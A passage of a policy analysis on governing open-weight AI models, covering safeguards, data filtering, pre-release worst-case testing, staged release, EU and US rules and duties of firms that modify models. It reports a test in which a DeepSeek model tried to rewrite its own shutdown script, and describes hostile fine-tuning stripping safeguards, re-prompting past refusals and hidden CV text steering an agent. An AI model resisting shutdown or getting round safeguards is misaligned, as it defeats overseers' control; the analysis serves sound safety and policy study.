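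### Safeguards after publication

Some of a hosted model's safeguards are separate programs that check requests and replies. A developer can publish these filters with the weights, but anyone running the model can leave them out. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test in which a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. This is one behaviour in one test, but it shows why good results for a hosted service are weak evidence that the weights are safe to publish.

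To account for this difference, DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights.

Other safeguards are part of the model itself, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often easily remove safeguards from open weights. Researchers have tried to make such training more durable and often report considerable success. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other teams test the same methods, even the best withstand only several hundred updates to the weights during hostile retraining.

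Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made models less safe. B could therefore damage L's safeguards by fine-tuning the model on past hiring decisions. L could warn B about this in its documentation, but only B can test the fine-tuned model.

### Filtering the training data

A developer may get a more durable safeguard by preventing the model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch. It used biology questions that are harmless in themselves but indicate whether a model has knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

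The filter searched each document for listed terms. In one version, it removed every document with at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. In another, a small language model reviewed these documents for part of the training and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the biology test, and about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained them on the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (the word fragments that models read), more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, which matters for well-meaning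 modifiers like B.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot of training. They expect the cost of good data to be a greater obstacle, since the research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were also much weaker than commercial ones, so the experiment could not show whether filtering works as well on frontier models.

The main limitation of filtering was that the models could still use information supplied with a question. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary before answering. An agent with a search tool could similarly look up what its model never learned. Adding another safeguard after training helped block answers to these questions, but no combination of defences held against every attack.

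According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering also seems more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. For example, it could keep much of virology out of L's model, but probably could not stop the model from treating career breaks as a bad sign. The model could pick up that tendency from many ordinary texts, and could learn it again from B's hiring data.

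OpenAI had a less encouraging result when it cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without this cut. This does not refute *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the data on a subject leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of it. It suggests that an official should ask how much data a developer removed, not just whether it filtered.

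Research in 2026 has mostly supported filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Rathi and Radford with language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering suppressed the unwanted knowledge more strongly in larger models. Developers of biological models also use filtering. For example, the makers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out data on many viruses.

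*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer of closed models could offer a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users. A developer of open models could adapt this by publishing only the weights of the filtered model. Biologists with a legitimate need could then use the unfiltered model through a monitored interface.

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still ranked filtering among the most durable defences, but warned against relying on it alone. The 2025 findings therefore still stand, including that filtering is weaker when someone supplies the missing information. It remains uncertain whether a very capable model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless texts.

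### Testing the worst case before release

Filtering reduces a model's knowledge, but a developer still has to find out what others could train it to do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained internal versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues assumed an expert adversary who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

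They compared these versions with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen:

- In biology, the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. It was generally the best of the open models, but often by a small margin.
- In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. In simulated attacks on computer networks, none of the models succeeded without hints.

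OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could significantly increase the danger of severe harm. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach this level either. Wallace and colleagues found that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them. OpenAI then published the weights.

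OpenAI did not retrain its competitors' open models in the same way, so it probably underestimated them and overstated the relative risk of gpt-oss. The test may still have underestimated what gpt-oss itself could do, because the researchers used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and an attacker with better ones might have achieved more.

Another weakness of comparing a model only with those already available is that small increases add up. If ten successive releases each raise the best open model's score on a test of dangerous ability by 5%, the score ends up 63% higher. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering the absolute risk as well.

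The specific comparisons are now out of date. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues judged that the best models were still well below expert hackers. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. Open models have advanced too. Hedlin cites a British government estimate from July 2026 that they were only four to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity.

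OpenAI's test method has lasted better than its results. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, has since done one for its Inkling models. It also ran safety tests and gave four outside organisations early access to look for problems, including help with weapons, harm to vulnerable users and attempts to evade human control. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models already pose.

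Outside testing makes that conclusion more credible, but the company still made the decision itself. Like OpenAI, it relied mainly on a comparison with other open models, so the problem of small increases remains.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also gather evidence by widening access gradually. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, a Chinese developer that helped write their framework, released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Z.AI cited the risk of misuse and first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then offered access through an interface, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

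The case for this approach is that a developer cannot close a model once it has published it. If L waits three months and finds nothing wrong, it has only delayed publication, whereas if it publishes immediately and then finds a serious danger, it has no remedy. Waiting also gives defenders time to repair the weaknesses that the model can find.

Staged release is a limited test because people who intend harm have good reason to wait until nobody is monitoring the model's use. A trial period with few incidents therefore shows that ordinary users have few problems, but it is much weaker evidence about deliberate misuse. The developer still needs to do its own worst-case testing.

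Tse and colleagues propose that developers sort models into three zones. A green model is safe enough to publish even after hostile modification, a yellow model should have a restricted or staged release, and a red model should stay unpublished. They would set lower limits for open models than for closed ones, because a developer that publishes weights cannot rely on monitoring to catch its mistakes. If a published model turns out to be red, others have to limit the damage, for example by removing copies from download sites or strengthening defences against attack.

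### Published weights under the EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code of Practice that covers models with systemic risk. It has no separate rules for open models, but several provisions work differently once the weights are public.

A lab's safeguards must be robust enough against attacks, including hostile fine-tuning, for the way it plans to distribute the model. L must meet a higher standard than M because it cannot rely on filters. The chapter's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data and withholding the weights at first.

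A lab must gather information about its model after release, but it does not have to monitor every use. It can collect users' feedback, follow public forums and software repositories, and support outside research. L could do all of this. Publishing the weights is also one permitted way to give independent evaluators access.

**Withdrawal.** A lab may release a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. If they become unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". The chapter makes no exception for published weights, although L could not recall them. The most sensible reading is therefore that L must judge before publication whether it could accept never being able to recall the model.

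A lab's duty to protect a model from theft ends when it publishes the model, because anyone can then download it. A lab is also exempt if its model is less capable than one already public. So if one lab published a very capable model, other labs would no longer have to protect less capable ones under this part of the Code.

**Incidents.** A lab must first report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The period starts when the lab learns that its model was involved, which could be much later for L than for M. But L must look for incidents by checking sources such as media reports and research papers, and must tell modifiers and users where to report problems.

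An incident report should also explain the cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output. M may have those inputs in its logs, but L would have to ask B for them. The chapter requires information only to the best of the lab's knowledge and lets the lab record what is missing, so L could comply with a report that leaves the cause unexplained.

### Which guardrails an open developer can meet

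| Guardrail | Can L meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model, including hostile modifications | In full | L has the weights and chooses when to publish |
| Document the model and its limits | In full | L knows how it trained and tested the model |
| Give reasons for the decision to publish | In full | L makes this decision alone |
| Track and report incidents | In part | L learns only what others report or make public |
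| Correct faults | In part | L can offer a new version but cannot install it |
| Monitor all use | No | Copies run on other people's computers |
| Block a harmful user | No | The user does not need L's permission to run a copy |
| Withdraw the model | No | L cannot delete existing copies |

A developer can meet a guardrail in full and still fail to prevent harm. L and M could both test carefully and miss a danger that somebody discovers a year later, but M could then correct or withdraw its model. L's tests therefore have to be more thorough than M's to give the public similar protection.

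L could do more about the guardrails it can meet only in part by putting a reporting address in the model's documentation, numbering every version and running a mailing list for security warnings. B could then easily learn about the misread dates, although L could not make B subscribe.

L could also make modified copies easier to trace. Casper and colleagues describe ways to hide an identifying mark in a model's weights, or to infer from the weights which earlier model it came from. These methods could help an investigator show that B's screening agent uses L's model even if B kept no records. Tse and colleagues caution that people can defeat both methods with some effort, so the methods will work better on careless firms than on firms determined to hide a model's origin.

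## The dispute over duties for developers of open models

Because Lab L cannot undo a release, legislators have to decide what L must do beforehand and whether other companies should share the duties. This became a public dispute in the United States in July 2026. On 16 July, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding ranking. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese labs that publish such models.

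On 24 July a group of technology companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia answered with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI also signed. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). On 27 July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that his company had "never advocated for a ban".

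Nvidia and Anthropic therefore both oppose a blanket ban, and the current dispute is about measures short of a ban. The proposals fall into five groups, and some people support proposals from more than one group.

| Position | What it would mean for Lab L |
|---|---|
| Lighter duties for open releases | L has fewer duties than Lab M, because it publishes its weights |
| The same duties whatever the licence | L and M have the same duties if their models are equally capable |
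| A risk test before release | L may publish only if its model passes |
| Restriction or licensing of the most capable weights | L needs a permit, or has to keep its best model to itself |
| Duties on hosts, cloud companies and exporters | L has few duties, but companies that distribute or run its model have more |

This dispute is mostly about cyberattacks, biological weapons and competition with China. Little of it concerns hiring, and none of the five positions would have helped the rejected applicant much.

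### Lighter duties for open releases

The letter's signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid dependence on one supplier. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of what it publishes, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside teams can find and repair weaknesses. They add that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

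Some think tanks use stronger language. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede American open-model developers the greatest single potential threat to the country's lead in AI. R Street's *Model Panic* argues that the United States is losing ground to China because of fear of open models.

The letter asks legislators to avoid "premature restrictions" and favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but it does not request a formal exception like the EU's. Its standard is reasonable for ordinary faults, such as a model that misreads dates, but poor for rare and severe harm, because thousands of people may have copies of the model by the time anyone demonstrates the harm.

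Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers for the purpose. Google and OpenAI also signed, although open models compete with their main products.

### The same duties whatever the licence

The main argument for giving developers of open and closed models equal duties is that a licence does not change what a model can do. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya says regulators should focus on "capability, risk and enforceable controls" instead of openness alone.

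California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already works this way and has no exception for open weights. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deploying it, so L would have to issue the same report when it publishes its weights as M does when it opens its interface.

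Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As later amended, it closely follows California's law and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois added its own frontier AI law in July 2026.

Equal treatment is easy to accept in California because the duties are mostly planning, publishing and reporting, which L can do as well as M. A law requiring every developer to be able to withdraw its model would also apply equally to both labs, but it would effectively ban L. California's compute threshold is also a weakness. Amodei points out that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, takes much less compute than training from scratch. A lab could therefore publish a very capable model that falls below the threshold of 10^26 operations and so outside the law.

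### A risk test before release

Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with full exemptions for less capable ones from start-ups and universities. He argues that whether open models pose more risk, and whether developers can reduce it, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He thinks this is close to a consensus, because the Trump administration has moved in the same direction and some companies have made similar proposals.

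He does not specify who would set the pass mark or what would happen to a model that failed. On the second question, California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

But tests can give wrong results. The Wire China's article warns that, without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, an open model could clear "a badly drawn line" and then spread worldwide. Since L could not undo such a mistake, its pass mark should probably be stricter than M's. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, so that the decision would not depend on a single pass or fail.

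### Restriction or licensing of the most capable weights

The best argument for restriction is that publication is permanent. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the open release of a model with dangerous capabilities as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", though it does not call for restrictions. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, no later fine or compensation would be adequate.

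China may be moving towards a tiered system. Cheung and Wang, in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), describe an emerging approach that allows free release of basic models, requires a security review for frontier models, and limits the most sensitive models to domestic use.

Many American proposals treat a model according to where it comes from rather than what it can do. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that Chinese models help China's military and displace American open-source developers. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List. SiliconANGLE notes that this would in effect have barred US companies from using the labs' models without a licence. Amodei objects that such a restriction would protect American AI companies from competition but would not make anyone safer, since legitimate American businesses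 are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. His objection is convincing on misuse but does not answer the complaint about displaced developers.

### Duties on hosts, cloud companies and exporters

Published weights still have to run on someone's computers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

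The duties could fall on cloud companies. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most users would have to rent machines or pay a company to run the model, and the provider could identify its customers and refuse some of them. Such duties would do little about small models, some of which run on a personal device, or about a government with its own data centre.

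Export rules could also restrict open models, but so far they have mostly spared them. A US rule of January 2025 covered chips, access to large computing facilities and some model weights, according to the German broadcaster DW. But it exempted any model whose developer had published the weights. The forum post *The open weight paradox* quotes the Commerce Department as saying that the benefits of open models "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

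On 12 June 2026 the department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's hosted models. Khawam explains that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality. The department has since reversed the decision.

China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 take almost the opposite approach. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through interfaces, websites and apps. They would also exclude technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

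The newest American measure is an interim rule on Chinese companies' remote access to computing, which the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026, according to a notice from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Amodei also wants to stop sales of powerful chips to China, which would put a duty on Nvidia and other exporters. Such rules could slow the training of future models, but they do not affect weights that are already public.

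### Marginal risk and the gap in cyber capability

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do without it. If ten open models can already find a certain kind of software flaw, an eleventh adds little. The marginal risk therefore depends on what the new model is compared with. SB 53 contains a strict version of the idea. A developer may disregard the risk from information that is publicly available in similar form, but only from a source other than an AI model, so L could point to a textbook but not to a rival's open model.

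In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as one released five months earlier.

AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Together these results show a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

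AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be shorter. On the other hand, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level. The estimate also covers only cyber capability. US government testers later found that Kimi K3 trailed leading American models by a wide margin on cyber exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes this result as consistent with the British figures.

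Both sides can use the estimate. A supporter of lighter duties can argue that an open release only makes available capabilities that closed models had in the spring. A critic can reply that a criminal could not freely use those closed models, because their developers monitor requests and close accounts. For that person, the relevant comparison is with the best open model already available. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but asking again was enough to get past the refusals. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models.

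The critic's comparison is better for judging misuse, but the lag is more useful for estimating how long defenders have to prepare. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. If the lag held, an open model of similar ability would appear between August and November 2026. Running that autumn's best open models on the same 70 tasks would show whether one had.

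However, test scores cannot establish how much harm a release adds. To measure that, investigators would have to record which model attackers used in real incidents and whether the attackers could have done the same without it. Researchers could also compare what one group achieves using an open model with its safeguards removed and what another achieves using only hosted models and the internet.

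Another dispute is whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's signatories think it does, and they have some support from cybersecurity, where Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off an attack. Amodei doubts this holds for biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. Patching software is much faster than vaccinating a population, so a finding in one field should not decide the rules for the other.

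### Competition, research and national independence

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) reports that three companies account for about 88% of large American firms' use of AI models through interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, which signed the open letter, but the figure is still a fair reason to worry about dependence on those companies. Open weights give their customers an alternative. AISI adds that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to weights.

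Critics of new duties, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that safety rules could entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). This objection is strong against a costly duty on every developer but much weaker against California's law, which reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The best evidence would be a list of models that developers delayed or withheld because of a particular rule, together with prices before and after major open releases.

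Open weights also help protect governments from losing access to AI models when another country restricts them. A hospital in Rio de Janeiro that runs its own copy of a model would not lose it because of a decision in Washington. The day after the United States restricted Anthropic's models in June, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, Rio's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Lawfare interprets both releases as responses to the American controls.

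Open weights secure a country's access only to the model versions it already has. In October 2026 Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, described Beijing's draft controls as a potential shift away from its long support for open models. If the best new Chinese models stayed in China, countries that had relied on Chinese models would still have working software, but it would fall further behind each year. Their independence therefore depends on whether local engineers can maintain and improve a model after its developer stops publishing new versions.

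### Whether the rules would reach Chinese developers

Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese labs, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face alone. If Lab L is in Hangzhou and has no American office, California would struggle to collect a fine from it. A strict law might then hold back American developers while the models that worry legislators remain available.

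This is probably the most serious practical objection to duties on developers. It applies less where a jurisdiction with a large market can make access conditional on compliance, because a lab that also sells hosted services there could lose that business. It hardly applies to duties on local hosts, because a government can enforce those wherever the weights come from.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks this may be possible because AI-assisted biological weapons threaten China too. Hedlin argues that agreement would be easier if the US and China both had leading open models, since each would be giving up something comparable. He proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American labs that deliver open models meeting set standards of safety and performance. This funding could increase the supply of safer models, but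 it would not stop anyone from downloading a dangerous one.

China's own decisions may matter more than foreign law. In July, officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to curb overseas access to the companies' best models, and the options went as far as barring public release. The consultation on the draft export controls closed on 15 November. If the final rules require a security review before a lab publishes frontier weights, the claim that regulation cannot reach Chinese developers will be much less persuasive. It would also help to know whether any Chinese lab has changed a release to comply with the EU's rules.

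### Whether American law protects weights as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. If model weights are speech, a law that stops a developer from publishing them could face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

The precedents concern software. In the 1990s the State Department stopped Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, from publishing an encryption program. A panel of the Ninth Circuit held that his source code was protected as speech, because cryptographers use code to express scientific ideas. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled. Two other appeals courts also protected source code, but one of them upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs.

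Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that these cases do not cover weights. Programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas, but even an expert cannot read billions of numbers, and people share weights so that a machine can run them.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view. He argues that weights are data, and that a language model's weights encode a collection of human writing that its developers chose. The Supreme Court protects people who compile other people's speech, even if they use algorithms. He adds that digital photographs are protected even though no one can read their raw data either.

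The comparison with a photograph is only partly convincing, because running a model produces text that nobody wrote, whereas decoding a photograph recovers a picture that somebody took. Paradis's argument about the choice of training data is stronger, and a law that barred models for their political slant should fail a First Amendment challenge. But a law aimed at a model's ability to write malware does not necessarily restrict a point of view. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defends a bill on this basis, because the bill would restrict only models whose developers could not certify them as reasonably safe from causing mass casualties or similar harm.

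Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it an open question whether model weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless. These would probably include clear criteria, a short deadline for the decision and quick access to a court. The recommendation is sensible because developers would benefit from these protections even if weights turned out not to be speech.

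Lighter duties also carry some legal risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that compulsory disclosure may also infringe free speech, and they describe California as an early test case. Courts could therefore hear a challenge to the duty to publish a safety framework before they hear one to any ban on publishing weights.

Only a court can settle whether weights are speech, but even if they are, evidence about marginal risk would affect whether a restriction on publishing them is upheld. A government would have a good chance of defending a restriction, even under strict scrutiny, if it could show that L's model would let a novice make a dangerous virus, that no available model already does, and that no safeguard would still work after publication. It would probably lose if it could show only that L had used a lot of computing power.

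## Who answers for a modified open model and the agents built on it

Firm B had fine-tuned Lab L's published model on past hiring data before the model screened the rejected applicant. If the fine-tuning introduced a fault, holding L responsible for it would make little sense. But treating everyone who adjusts a model as its builder would be excessive.

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a model provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also interpret the open-source exception, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute, the Commission takes that as an indication of such a change.

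A modifier above that threshold usually answers only for its own change. It documents the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary cover only the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties for such models.

Applying the rule also requires knowing who made the change. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. B controls its copy of L's model, so B is clearly the modifier. If Firm C fine-tuned Lab M's closed model through M's interface, M might count as the modifier because it would still control the weights.

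### How far Firm B is from the line

Suppose L used 6 × 10^24 operations to train its model. The threshold for B to become a model provider is then a third of that, or 2 × 10^24 operations. If B's fine-tuning took 10^21 operations, it used one two-thousandth of the threshold.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token of text. L could therefore have reached its total by training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

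6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24

By the same estimate, B's fine-tuning used about 1.7 billion tokens, or 1.7 million CVs of 1,000 tokens each. To reach the threshold, B would need to train on 3.3 billion CVs, about seven for every person in the EU.

The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. For ordinary fine-tuning, the rule therefore depends on whether the modifier trained on more than a third as much text as the original developer. The Commission chose a relative threshold because, under a fixed one, a firm fine-tuning a large model could exceed the threshold while another firm using the same data on a small model stayed below it.

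B may not know how much computing L used. If B cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed line:

| Original model | Substitute line |
|---|---|
| Without systemic risk | One third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations |
| With systemic risk | One third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations |

B would still be at only about 3% of the first of these. But this substitute is one-sixtieth of the true threshold for L's model, so a firm that used 10^23 operations would become a model provider only if it did not know L's figure. This stops modifiers from benefiting from not knowing the figure, but it is a little unfair to them because L may be legally entitled to withhold it.

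The Commission expects few modifiers to meet the criterion at present and calls it "primarily forward-looking". Courts do not have to follow the criterion, so *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, recommends adding a rule on modified models to the Act. The study calls this rule an "Article 25 for GPAI" (general-purpose AI).

### Small changes that affect safety

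The main objection to the rule is that a small change can make a model much more dangerous. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, retraining on fewer than 30 million tokens defeated safeguards added after training. That much retraining would take about 2 × 10^19 operations on a model of L's size, or one hundred-thousandth of the line. A larger model might need more data, but the retraining would still be far below the line. Someone could remove L's safeguards, publish the result and have no duties as a model provider.

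Several firms could also modify a model in turn. If four firms each used a quarter of L's original computing, their total would equal L's, but none would exceed the threshold, because the criterion applies to each modification separately.

One reply is that duties for AI systems do not depend on the amount of computing used. B is the provider of a high-risk screening agent however little it fine-tuned the model, so it has to test the agent for bias and manage its risks. The same is true of some bans. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the July amendments prohibit systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They also prohibit supplying a system without reasonable measures to prevent such use. A firm that adapted an open image model for this purpose could not defend itself by showing that it used little computing.

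This reply works well for B but poorly for somebody who uploads only the modified weights, because weights alone are a model, not a system. The next firm to build on them may have system-level duties, but only if its product is on the high-risk list or another rule covers it. If L's original model has systemic risk, L should have considered hostile fine-tuning before release. Otherwise, quite possibly nobody has a duty under the Act to check what the uploader did.

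Another reply is that a lower threshold would burden thousands of small developers. The European Commission says it set a high threshold so that most people could adapt models without becoming providers. It does not estimate how many developers avoid becoming providers as a result, but the number is probably large, judging by Luong's count of models derived from Qwen.

The argument that a lower threshold would overburden modifiers is weaker than it first appears for ordinary models, because a modifier has to document only its own change. It is much stronger for models with systemic risk, where a company of three people could have to evaluate a frontier model. But removing the safeguards from those models could also do the most harm.

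Legislators could use something other than computing to decide which modifiers have duties. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) compares several tests, including these four:

| Test | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of fine-tuning | Fairly easy to measure | "Not a good proxy for risk on its own" |
| Type of data, such as material on biological weapons | Targets changes that are more likely to increase some risks | Misses other kinds of modification, and the data may be hard to classify |
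| Improvement in capabilities | Probably a good guide to some risks | Someone has to test the model, and only after the change |
| Way of releasing the modified model | May help predict harmful use | Developers may switch to other kinds of release |

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to sort modifications by kind. They class system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and larger fine-tuning, training on human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) as substantial. This would cover the person who strips out L's safeguards, however little computing that takes. It would be less helpful in the case of B, which might accidentally weaken the safeguards through what looks like a minor adjustment.

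One reasonable compromise would keep the one-third threshold for the full duties and add a light duty below it. Anyone who commercially publishes a modified model could be required to name the original, describe the change and state whether they repeated the safety tests. Malicious uploaders would ignore this, but honest modifiers could comply in an hour or two, and firms that build on their models would know what to test.

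### What Firm B has to find out for itself

B's high-risk duties start in December 2027 and are the same whether or not L gives it any documents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a firm building an agent must obtain the model provider's documentation and account for the model's known limitations in its own risk management. C can ask M for that documentation, but L may not have written any if it qualifies for the open-source exception.

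Bertelsmann Stiftung argues that firms in high-risk fields cannot meet their legal duties without adequate information from the model's developer, and suggests limiting the exception to small and medium-sized developers. This limit would help B if L is a large company. But B's disadvantage is narrower than Bertelsmann Stiftung implies, because most of the information B lacks is about how L trained the model, not how to use it.

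B also does not have to reconstruct L's training data. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) reads the Act as requiring a firm to document only the layers it controls: the data it used for fine-tuning, any data it used to align the model's behaviour, and any document collection the finished system searches.

| B's duty | What L's public information offers | What B has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks (Article 9) | General capabilities and limitations | How the fine-tuned model treats career breaks and unusual CVs |
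| Govern data (Article 10) | A summary of the training content | Whether B's hiring data is representative, and whether the finished agent is biased |
| Inform users (Article 13) | Inputs, outputs and technical instructions | What a mark means and when it is unreliable |
| Ensure accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Perhaps some general test results | How often the agent is wrong, and whether text hidden in a CV can change its answer |

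Most of B's questions concern its own product, so even complete documentation from L would not have answered them. Because the weights are open, B can keep an untouched copy of L's model and run it and the fine-tuned version on the same CVs. If the original marks 5% of them and the fine-tuned version marks 15%, B's hiring data is the likely cause.

Some bias tests need sensitive information, such as data about applicants' health. Mayer Brown explains that the amended Act allows firms to process such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, subject to safeguards. B could therefore check whether its agent is more likely to mark people whose career breaks were due to illness.

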